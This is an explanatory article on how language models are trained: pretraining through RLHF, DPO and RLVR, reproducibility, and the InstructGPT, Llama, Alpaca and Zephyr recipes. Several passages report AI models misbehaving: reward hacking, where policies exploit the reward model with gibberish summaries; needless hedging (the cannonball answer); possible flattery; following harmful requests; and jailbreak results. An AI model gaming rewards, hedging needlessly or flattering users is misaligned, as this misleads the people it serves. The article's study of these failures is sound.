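# Standard Training and Fine-Tuning Pipelines for Generative Models, and How They Spread

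## The stages of training and what it means to reproduce them

A generative model is a computer model that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on a large collection of examples. Large language models, which power chat assistants, generate text. Developers in many companies, universities and countries build them in much the same way. They train a neural network on trillions of words of raw text, then on a smaller body of selected text, then on example answers to questions, and finally on some signal of which answers are good. Engineers call the full specification of such a process (its stages, data, algorithms and settings, in order) a recipe. Recipes pass between developers quickly and often in pieces, so a dataset from one laboratory or a default setting in a free software library can end up in models built by developers who never spoke to one another. This sharing saves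 a great deal of work and can make results easier to check, but it can also spread mistakes, including mistakes in the training that is supposed to make models refuse harmful requests.

The leading commercial developers do not publish their training methods in full. Many others make open-weight releases, which include the finished model and little else. The stages of training are easiest to see in a fully open release, which also includes the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training). Instella-MoE, a language model from the chip maker AMD with 16 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), is a convenient example because *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) gives the data and settings for every stage.

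### From raw text to a base model

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one, and pretraining adjusts the parameters (also called weights) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the standard objective. Written as a loss to make small, for a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, it is

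$$L_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ means all the tokens before position $t$. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss. One that it gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own answers, and this is why the stage can be so large. Instella-MoE's pretraining ran through 7.1 trillion tokens of web pages, mathematics, code and scientific text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. By the end the loss was roughly 1.7 per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 18 percent for the right token.

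Midtraining keeps the pretraining loss and changes the data. *Notes on Midtraining* (Wolfe, 2026) describes it as a planned stage between general pretraining and post-training that shifts the mixture toward more carefully selected text. Continued pretraining uses almost identical code, but the term usually means specializing a finished model, often someone else's. Wolfe acknowledges that papers use the two terms inconsistently. AMD's team midtrained Instella-MoE on about 100 billion tokens heavy in mathematics, code, science and worked reasoning. They ran the stage three times with slightly different mixtures and averaged the weights of the three models. The averaged model scored 80.9 across twelve benchmarks, compared with 79.7 for the best single version and 77.8 before midtraining.

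Two further rounds, of about 194 billion and 20 billion tokens, extended the length of text the model could handle from 4,096 tokens to 65,536. The first round lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.1 to 62.8. The second, weighted toward mathematics and code, raised it to 81.5 but modestly reduced long-document performance. A training stage can undo part of an earlier one, and much of a recipe consists of repairing such losses.

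The amount of midtraining varies widely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 3.2 trillion tokens of midtraining for SmolLM3, a small open model, including its long-context training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an open midtraining recipe run to 500 billion tokens. Measures of how well the model would respond to later training were still improving between 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

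The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions as if continuing an exam paper. The textbook description of a base model as one trained only on raw text is out of date. Instella-MoE's pretraining data included a collection in the style of instruction examples, and its midtraining mixture contained instructions and reasoning traces. Some behavior that seems to come from later stages may therefore start in pretraining or midtraining.

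### From base model to assistant

Post-training covers everything done to the base model to make it a usable assistant or reasoner. It takes much less computing than base training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest model had about nine days of post-training after 47 days of base training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The data are prompts paired with responses worth imitating, about 2.9 million of them for Instella-MoE, many with the reasoning written out before the answer. The loss is the pretraining loss with one change: it counts only the tokens of the response. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$,

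$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Peru?" and the response is "Lima." If the response is three tokens (the word, the full stop and a marker for the end of the answer) and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. The question affects all three probabilities because the model reads it first, but its tokens add no terms to the loss. Pretraining on the same string would also have trained the model to predict the question. In practice, a mask marks the tokens to leave out of the loss. For coding agents, the mask also covers tool output. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) masks both user and tool tokens, so the model does not train on predicting what its tools will return.

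The mask depends on knowing where the response begins, which the chat template marks. A language model receives a single stream of tokens, with no built-in division into messages. The template is a formatting rule that turns a list of messages into such a stream, with one marker that opens the user's turn, another that opens the assistant's, and usually a slot for standing instructions. Fine-tuning on text in this format teaches the model what the markers mean, so whoever runs the model later has to use the same format. Templates can also include other settings, such as the flag in Apertus 1.5, a fully open model from a group of Swiss public institutions, that makes the model reason at length before answering. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that this mode raises mathematical reasoning scores by up to 20 points on the smaller of its two models.

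Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank (the width of the thin matrices) of 16, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 131,000, less than one percent as many. The result is a small file that anyone with the base model can add to it. Even a small file like this can change a model's behavior substantially. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models as tutors, reports that training toward a teaching metric made the model's behavior collapse in every test case, even at a rank of one.

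Preference tuning starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgment of which is better. The older method first trains a reward model to predict such judgments, while direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs. Instella-MoE's DPO stage used 150,000 pairs, labeled by which model wrote each response rather than by human comparison. The preferred response came from Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected one from a model in the same family with about a fiftieth as many parameters, on the theory that the model being trained learns from the gap in quality between the two. The peak learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was more than a thousand times lower than in SFT.

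Reinforcement learning (RL) comes last in Instella-MoE's sequence. The model writes responses, each response is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program does the scoring. AMD's team used 29,800 prompts with checkable instructions, such as a limit on length, and the reward was the fraction of instructions that a response followed. At each of 1,400 steps, the model wrote eight responses to each of 64 prompts, and an algorithm called GRPO compared each response with the others to the same prompt. The score on a test of instruction following rose from 77.1 to 84.1, but the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 73.2 to 65.2. To improve instruction following without losing mathematical ability, the team went back to the DPO model and used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs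 or probabilities. They trained it to match the token probabilities of two teachers, the RL-trained model on instruction prompts and the DPO model itself on everything else. The resulting model scored 83.7 on instruction following and 73.4 on the AIME.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste as scored by a learned judge, and RLVR teaches judgment as scored by a program. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, instead sort methods by who wrote the text that the model trains on. SFT and the usual form of DPO use text from elsewhere, which can show the model behavior it would not yet produce. RL uses the model's own attempts, so it corrects mistakes the model actually makes. This difference helps explain why developers combine the stages, but it does not determine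 their order. Xu and colleagues, for example, put RLVR before DPO.

### Three senses of "reproducible"

People who call a training result reproducible can mean at least three different things, and a recipe may be reproducible in one sense but not the others.

In the strictest sense, reproducing a training run means getting identical weights from identical data, code and random seed (the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data). This fails surprisingly often. Computers round when they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and a graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel without a fixed order. These tiny differences can grow over hundreds of thousands of training steps. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading Chinese open-weight model, traces most of the problem to this unfixed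 order of addition. PyTorch, the most widely used training library, has a deterministic mode, but its guarantee covers only one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

The obstacle to repeating a training run exactly seems to be overhead. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that exact repetition is a tractable engineering problem, citing work on running finished models in which the overhead fell from about 62 percent to about 34 percent. DeepSeek also wrote its own low-level routines to make training deterministic, with what it calls minimal overhead. An outside group with different machines has no guarantee of an exact repeat. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues retrained a small model from its original seed, with starting weights identical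 to the last bit. They then gave the original and the reruns the same safety training and tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The reruns resembled the original only slightly more than models from a new seed did.

Researchers often settle for less than an exact repeat of training. *The learner who does not learn* did not fix a seed, so nobody can repeat its training bit for bit, but it released the trained LoRA matrices, which let anyone recompute the published analyses exactly. How a second training run would have turned out remains unknown.

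The second sense is that the same recipe gives a similar model. This is what most developers want when they copy a recipe, and it requires much more disclosure than a set of final weights. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which studies whether one can tell which texts a model trained on, started from a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier fully open model from the developers of Olmo 3, and ran midtraining, SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR. This was possible because the developers had published the checkpoint, the data files and the settings.

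*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing only the seed moved scores about twice as much as the usual error bar would suggest. That error bar reflects only the limited number of test questions. Gains of half a point, like the one between Instella-MoE's DPO model and its final version, are therefore hard to interpret without measuring how much scores vary between seeds. Even when a reproduction matches the original's average safety score, the two models can fail on different prompts. Chang and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining data had a good deal to do with how often jailbreaks worked on a model but little to do with which ones worked.

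The third sense is that a finding holds on other base models. Liu and colleagues' DPO recipe worked on a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, but it made Instella-MoE less accurate. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a separate mechanism keeps the load even across them. When that mechanism ran during DPO, the router's top-ranked expert changed for 54 percent of tokens. Turning it off reduced the figure to 5 percent, and DPO then helped. The recipe had depended on a property of the model that went unstated because every model used to have it.

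Undisclosed training data can cause the same problem, which is then harder to diagnose. Ettinger and colleagues observe that most public research on RLVR starts from open-weight models whose training data is undisclosed. If that data already included the test questions, even a meaningless reward can appear to work as well as a correct one, and the result is weak evidence about any other model.

### How a recipe travels

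A recipe can reach a new developer by at least five routes, and most models draw on several at once.

- Papers describe methods that others then write into their own code, as AMD's team did with a list of published changes to GRPO.
- Code libraries carry methods in working form, along with default settings that a user may never look at.
- Datasets can move between stages as well as between developers: in *EngGPT2* (2026), 46 percent of the midtraining mixture is a set that the makers of Olmo 3 built for SFT.
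- Outputs of stronger models become training data for other models, and Instella-MoE's preference pairs carry Qwen3's way of reasoning into a model that AMD trained from scratch.
- Staff who change employer take along knowledge that no paper records, though this route is the hardest to document: Valentina Pyatkin appears under the Allen Institute for AI in the Olmo 3 author list and under ETH Zurich in the one for Apertus 1.5, which could mean a move or simply a joint post.

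## InstructGPT and the three-step recipe

The first post-training recipe to spread widely came from OpenAI. GPT-3, its 2020 base model, could continue almost any text but was unreliable at doing what a user asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. People wrote example answers, then ranked the model's own answers, and finally reinforcement learning pushed the model toward the kind of answer they had ranked highly. Using rankings to guide reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022, and for a while "post-training" mostly meant this sequence.

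### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the system did. In a video game, the score can be the reward, but nobody has a formula for a good backflip or a good summary. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the reward from people. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a program playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, and picked the better clip. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The team kept collecting comparisons during training because otherwise the program could learn to exploit weaknesses in the predicted reward.

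*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts, with a training set of 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries from its 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. InstructGPT applied nearly the same method to the tasks OpenAI's customers requested. Paul Christiano is an author of all three papers, so some of the know-how probably moved with people as well as through publications.

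### Demonstrations and rankings

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce the human data. In the first step, the contractors wrote answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. They also wrote most of the prompts, because customers at the time rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations with the usual SFT loss, making 16 passes through the data. The loss on held-out examples rose after the first pass, which is normally a reason to stop training, but the team continued because further passes improved people's ratings of the answers.

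The second step used about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers. For each one, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the model. Ranking nine answers is much quicker than judging the 36 pairs that they form, and the ranking settles all 36. These pairs trained a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer outputs a single score in place of probabilities for the next token. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss is

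$$L_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $r_\phi$ is the score and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person would prefer the chosen answer with probability 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the scores were the other way round, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. Only the gap matters. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so OpenAI's team shifted the scores until the human demonstrations averaged zero.

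The pairs from one ranking overlap because each answer appears in several of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfit within a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch solved the problem and reduced computation. The team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for every size of InstructGPT, including the largest, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

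The reward model can't be much better than the judgments it learns from, and contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. In a test that split the contractors into groups, reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose judgments they had trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6 percent. This suggests that the models learned more than the quirks of individual raters. However, all the groups came from the same small pool and worked from instructions written by OpenAI's researchers.

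### Reinforcement learning and its two restraints

The third step used about 31,000 prompts from customers and needed no further human labels. The algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI had introduced in 2017. The model writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value model, estimates the final score from each point in the response. PPO makes tokens more likely when the result is better than the estimate and less likely when it is worse. To limit each update, PPO stops pushing a token's probability further in one direction once it has moved about 20 percent from its value when the model wrote the response.

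The full objective, which training tries to make large, has two more terms:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r_\phi(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\big[ \log P_\theta(w) \big]$$

In the first expectation, $x$ is a customer's prompt and $y$ is the model's response to it. In the second, $w$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data.

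The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It lowers the reward when the model drifts away from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model it started from. OpenAI set $\beta$ to 0.02. If the model gives each token of a 50-token response twice the probability that the SFT model would, the logarithm of the ratio is 50 × 0.69, or about 35. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives a penalty of 0.69 points. On the reward model's scale, a gap of 0.69 between two answers means that people would prefer the higher-scoring one two to one. The drift therefore raises the total reward only if it improves the response's score by more than 0.69.

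Without such a penalty, the model learns to produce bad responses that score well. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers with progressively weaker penalties and asked people to judge the results. A little optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, people's ratings fell while the predicted ratings stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One over-optimized summary, of a Reddit post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics, began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of other posts reused the same odd phrases, and many ended in "pls halp". The reward model's training comparisons contained no text like this, so its scores for these summaries were unreliable. The penalty keeps responses close to the kind that people had judged and discourages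 the model from answering everything the same way.

The term with $\gamma$ mixes ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning. OpenAI's team added it after finding that PPO alone made the model worse at standard academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an alignment tax, meaning a price in ability for making a model behave as intended. These are their scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, which answered without seeing worked examples first:

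| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in pretraining data recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation but little of it on DROP. The model trained only to imitate demonstrations had already fallen to 15.8 on DROP, so reinforcement learning was probably not the main cause of the loss there.

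Strengthening the KL penalty instead did not fully restore the test scores, even when the team raised $\beta$ to 100 times its normal value, and it sharply reduced the reward. The team tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference. The penalty probably fell short because it applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so it does not directly preserve how the model handles a reading test or a French sentence. Pretraining text covers a much wider range.

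### What the contractors preferred

In the best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 was given a prefix designed to make it follow instructions. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is one day at a thousand trillion operations per second), less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. The small amount of extra computing helps explain why other developers wanted to copy the method.

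The comparison favored InstructGPT in some ways. Most of the test prompts came from customers who were already using early versions of it, and the judges came from the same pool of contractors as the trainers. When OpenAI's team checked both points, the results held up on prompts written for GPT-3, and contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences. The result is solid evidence of what these customers wanted, but it does not mean that the small model knew more. On SQuADv2, it scored about 45, well below the large GPT-3's 64.

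The effect on safety was mixed. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21 percent against 41 percent). When asked to be respectful, the largest InstructGPT model scored 0.20 on an automatic measure of toxicity, compared with 0.23 for GPT-3. But when asked to be as biased and offensive as possible, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. InstructGPT was better at following instructions, including harmful ones, and OpenAI had not yet trained it to refuse. During training, the contractors were also told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness.

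The reward model also learned unintended preferences. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedged answers to simple questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that this could not be predicted accurately. The team had instructed its contractors to favor modesty about uncertain facts, and suspected that they had rewarded hedging in general. A model can learn to flatter users in the same way if raters reward flattering answers.

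### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta, another large developer, adapted the recipe for its Llama models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a chat model that began with SFT on 27,540 examples. Meta's team had millions of examples from outside sources but got better results by setting them aside and paying for fewer, cleaner ones. They then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model and found the model's often just as good. So they shifted more of the annotation budget from writing answers to comparing them, and collected more than 1.4 million comparisons.

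Annotators also recorded how much better the preferred answer was, on a four-point scale. Meta's reward-model loss is the same as OpenAI's, except that it subtracts a margin $m$ from the gap between the two answers' scores. The margin is larger when the annotator saw a clear difference. With scores of 1.5 and 0.5, a margin of 1 raises the loss from 0.31 to 0.69. This trains the model to score clearly different answers further apart than nearly equal ones.

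The Llama 2 team trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict, as when someone asks for detailed instructions for making a bomb. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2 percent of the time and the safety model 56.2 percent. On safety comparisons, the gap was smaller, with the safety model right 64.5 percent of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8 percent, perhaps because the helpfulness model had also trained on safety data. These averages are low because many of the pairs were close calls. On safety pairs where annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, the safety model was right 94.3 percent of the time. Both models also trained on public comparisons, including sets from OpenAI and Anthropic, so judgments that other companies had paid for helped shape Llama 2.

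The InstructGPT paper had noted that the steps could be repeated, and Meta built its method around repeating them. It collected new comparisons every week. As the chat model improved, its answers became less like those the reward model had learned from, and the reward model became less accurate, so each round needed comparisons of the latest model's answers. The first four of the five rounds used only rejection sampling. In this method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that answer as if it were a demonstration. Meta added PPO on top after the fourth round. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the samples, and the smaller models trained on its output, which is a form of distillation.

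The third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines, apparently because it had trained only on samples from the previous round. Meta's team then added the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training data and reported that this fixed the problem, but gave no figures.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's next generation of models. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, summarize Llama 3's post-training as six rounds of the same loop. In each round, Meta trained a reward model, sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the best, fine-tuned on them, and then applied DPO, which learns directly from preferred and rejected answers. The best models from one round generated the samples for the next. Meta used the reward model to filter training data, not for online reinforcement learning, in which a model updates continually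 on responses it has just written.

PPO needs a lot of computing power because the training program usually has to hold three or four models in memory and generate text as it goes. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, Meta tried PPO for Llama 3 and found that DPO needed less computing on large models and performed better. This finding applies to one company's models and data, but Meta had the resources to use either method.

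### Reproducing RLHF from outside

Meta had the money to rebuild RLHF in its own way, but people outside the large companies struggled to get OpenAI's version to work at all. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, give several reasons: small programming choices can decide whether training is stable, open-ended answers are difficult to grade, and each attempt takes a long time. They therefore went back to the 2020 summarization work, where outputs are short and bad ones are easy to spot. OpenAI's release of the comparisons and a trained model also helped. Their paper lists 25 details that matter for the result, several of which were missing or wrong in the original paper.

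- The reward model gives its score at the special token that marks the end of a text, so a summary that never ends has no meaningful score. Stiennon and colleagues did not explain how they dealt with this. Huang's team noticed that OpenAI's released model always stopped in time, and inferred from older OpenAI code that an unfinished summary probably received a fixed score of −1.
- The original run used a million training episodes, but the dataset held only 116,722 posts. Huang's team made what they call "an educated guess" that OpenAI had gone through the posts about eight and a half times, reshuffling them after each pass.
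- The paper gave the spread of the reward layer's random starting weights as $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the width of the model. OpenAI's code used $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, which is far larger for any real model.

Another problem came from padding, the tokens that training programs add to bring short texts up to a standard length. The loss ignores these tokens. Many people use the end-of-text token as padding for convenience, so the loss also ignores the real end of the text, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues used a separate padding token, and their models learned to end their summaries.

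With these details in place, the method worked. The team trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open base models, and larger models did better, as in the original. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model used as the judge, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80 percent of the time. The reproduction showed that the same recipe gave similar behavior on a different base model, but its percentages aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI used human judges and GPT-3.5 may favor longer summaries.

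Huang's team also trained every size with four random seeds and published the failures. Two runs with the smallest model failed in the way Stiennon and colleagues had described. They had higher rewards than the other runs, but the judge preferred their summaries less than 20 percent of the time. One summary began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia" and went on without spaces. All the runs used the same code, data and settings, including the KL penalty, so the penalty reduces the risk of over-optimization but doesn't eliminate it. Someone who had trained only one model could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the recipe was reliable or that it didn't work.

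Even a detailed paper can simplify what its developers did. In the main text on InstructGPT, the SFT model is the starting point for both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. According to the appendix, however, the final reward model started from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public academic datasets, "mostly for historical reasons", and the reinforcement learning started from a separate model trained on the demonstrations for only two epochs, with 10 percent pretraining data mixed in. Someone who copied the three-step diagram would therefore have built a different pipeline, although OpenAI's team found that neither choice made much difference.

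### What remains in 2026

Developers have abandoned much of the original recipe. Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the Olmo models, reviews its parts in the June 2026 Interconnects podcast *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*. Other models now write most of the examples for SFT, so developers use few human demonstrations. Lambert thinks some human comparisons are probably still in use but guesses that synthetic data plays a much bigger role. Reward models still exist, but they are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning, which now relies heavily on rewards that a program can check.

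The order of the three steps has changed less than the methods used in them. Most developers still fine-tune on examples before they start reinforcement learning (RL), though Timbers points out that this stage now often serves mainly to prepare the model for a much longer RL run. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the size of each update but drops the value model. DPO replaced PPO in Llama 3, but according to Timbers it has nearly disappeared from the leading recipes. Some smaller developers, such as the makers of Instella-MoE and Apertus 1.5, still use it. This account covers only what developers have made public, and the companies with the strongest models publish little about how much human feedback they still collect.

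## Zephyr and cheap preference tuning on AI-generated data

InstructGPT depended on about 40 contractors, and Llama 2 on more than 1.4 million human comparisons. Few universities or small companies could pay for either. During 2023 they found that a stronger model could instead write the example answers and judge which of several answers was best. Once one group had paid for such data and published it, others could run all the training in a few hours.

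### Instructions written by a model

The idea of generating instructions automatically predates ChatGPT's success. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started from 175 tasks that the researchers and their labmates had written, each with one worked example. They showed GPT-3 eight instructions from this pool, usually six written by people and two it had generated earlier, and had it produce more. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. For classification tasks, they had it choose the label before writing the input, because otherwise it tended to produce only one kind of input, such as grammatical sentences for a task about spotting bad grammar. A filter removed new instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones, and the rest joined the pool.

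The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples, many of them wrong. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 and judged the instruction sensible in 92 percent of cases but the answer acceptable in only 58 percent. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data nevertheless raised its score on unfamiliar tasks, measured by word overlap with a reference answer, from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. GPT-3 had generated the data itself, so the training probably added little knowledge. Before the training, the model mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and did not stop when an answer was complete.

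Wang and colleagues also kept the instructions but had text-davinci-003, a later and stronger InstructGPT model, rewrite the answers. GPT-3 trained on the new answers did 10 percent better in human ratings. More data of the original quality would have helped less, since the gains nearly leveled off after 16,000 instructions.

At Stanford, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used the stronger teacher, text-davinci-003, to write both the instructions and the answers for *Alpaca*. They simplified the procedure and requested 20 instructions at a time, which brought the price of 52,000 examples below $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model that Meta had recently released for non-commercial use, took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, five of the students who built Alpaca preferred its answers 90 times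 and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

That test was small and its judges had a stake in the result, and the group acknowledged its limits. Alpaca made up facts more often than its teacher model, and wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. It also lacked adequate safety training. The group restricted it to academic research, partly for this reason and partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to build competing models. The group later shut down the public demo, citing hosting costs and weak content filters, but anyone could still repeat the training from the released data and code.

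### Zephyr's dialogues and comparisons

Alpaca reproduced only the first of InstructGPT's three steps. Later in 2023 a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, reproduced the rest without any human labels. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes a chat model built on Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral AI.

For SFT, the Zephyr team used UltraChat, a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT. They first trained on all of it, but the resulting model made capitalization mistakes and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The team then corrected the capitalization, filtered out the unwanted responses and kept about 200,000 dialogues.

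The comparisons came from a second public dataset, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which contains 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets. Four models answered each prompt, picked at random from a pool of 17 chat models that ranged from GPT-4 down to the weak Alpaca. GPT-4 then read all four answers together and rated each from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It also read each answer alone, wrote a critique and gave an overall score.

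GPT-4 agreed with individual student judges about 60 percent of the time on 400 pairs, with ties counted, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The students agreed with one another slightly less often. Replacing one student with GPT-4 therefore made little difference to consistency on ordinary chat questions, but all the labels then reflected one model's habits of judgment instead of those of different people.

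Hugging Face turned each set of four answers into one pair, with the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. The team thought that always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer would make the comparisons too easy.

### How DPO removes the reward model

With pairs in hand, OpenAI would have trained a reward model and then run PPO. Zephyr's team used DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues had introduced in May 2023. DPO starts from the same objective as InstructGPT's third step, without the pretraining term: a high reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. For one prompt $x$, the aim is to find the model $P$ that maximizes

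$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution that multiplies each response's probability under the SFT model by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, P_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

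$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{P^*(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $P$ and $P^*$. The first term does not depend on $P$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $P = P^*$, so the best model is $P^*$.

Nobody can compute $P^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. The reward-model loss, however, uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtraction removes it. Replacing $P^*$ with the model being trained, $P_\theta$, gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

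$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{P_{\text{SFT}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

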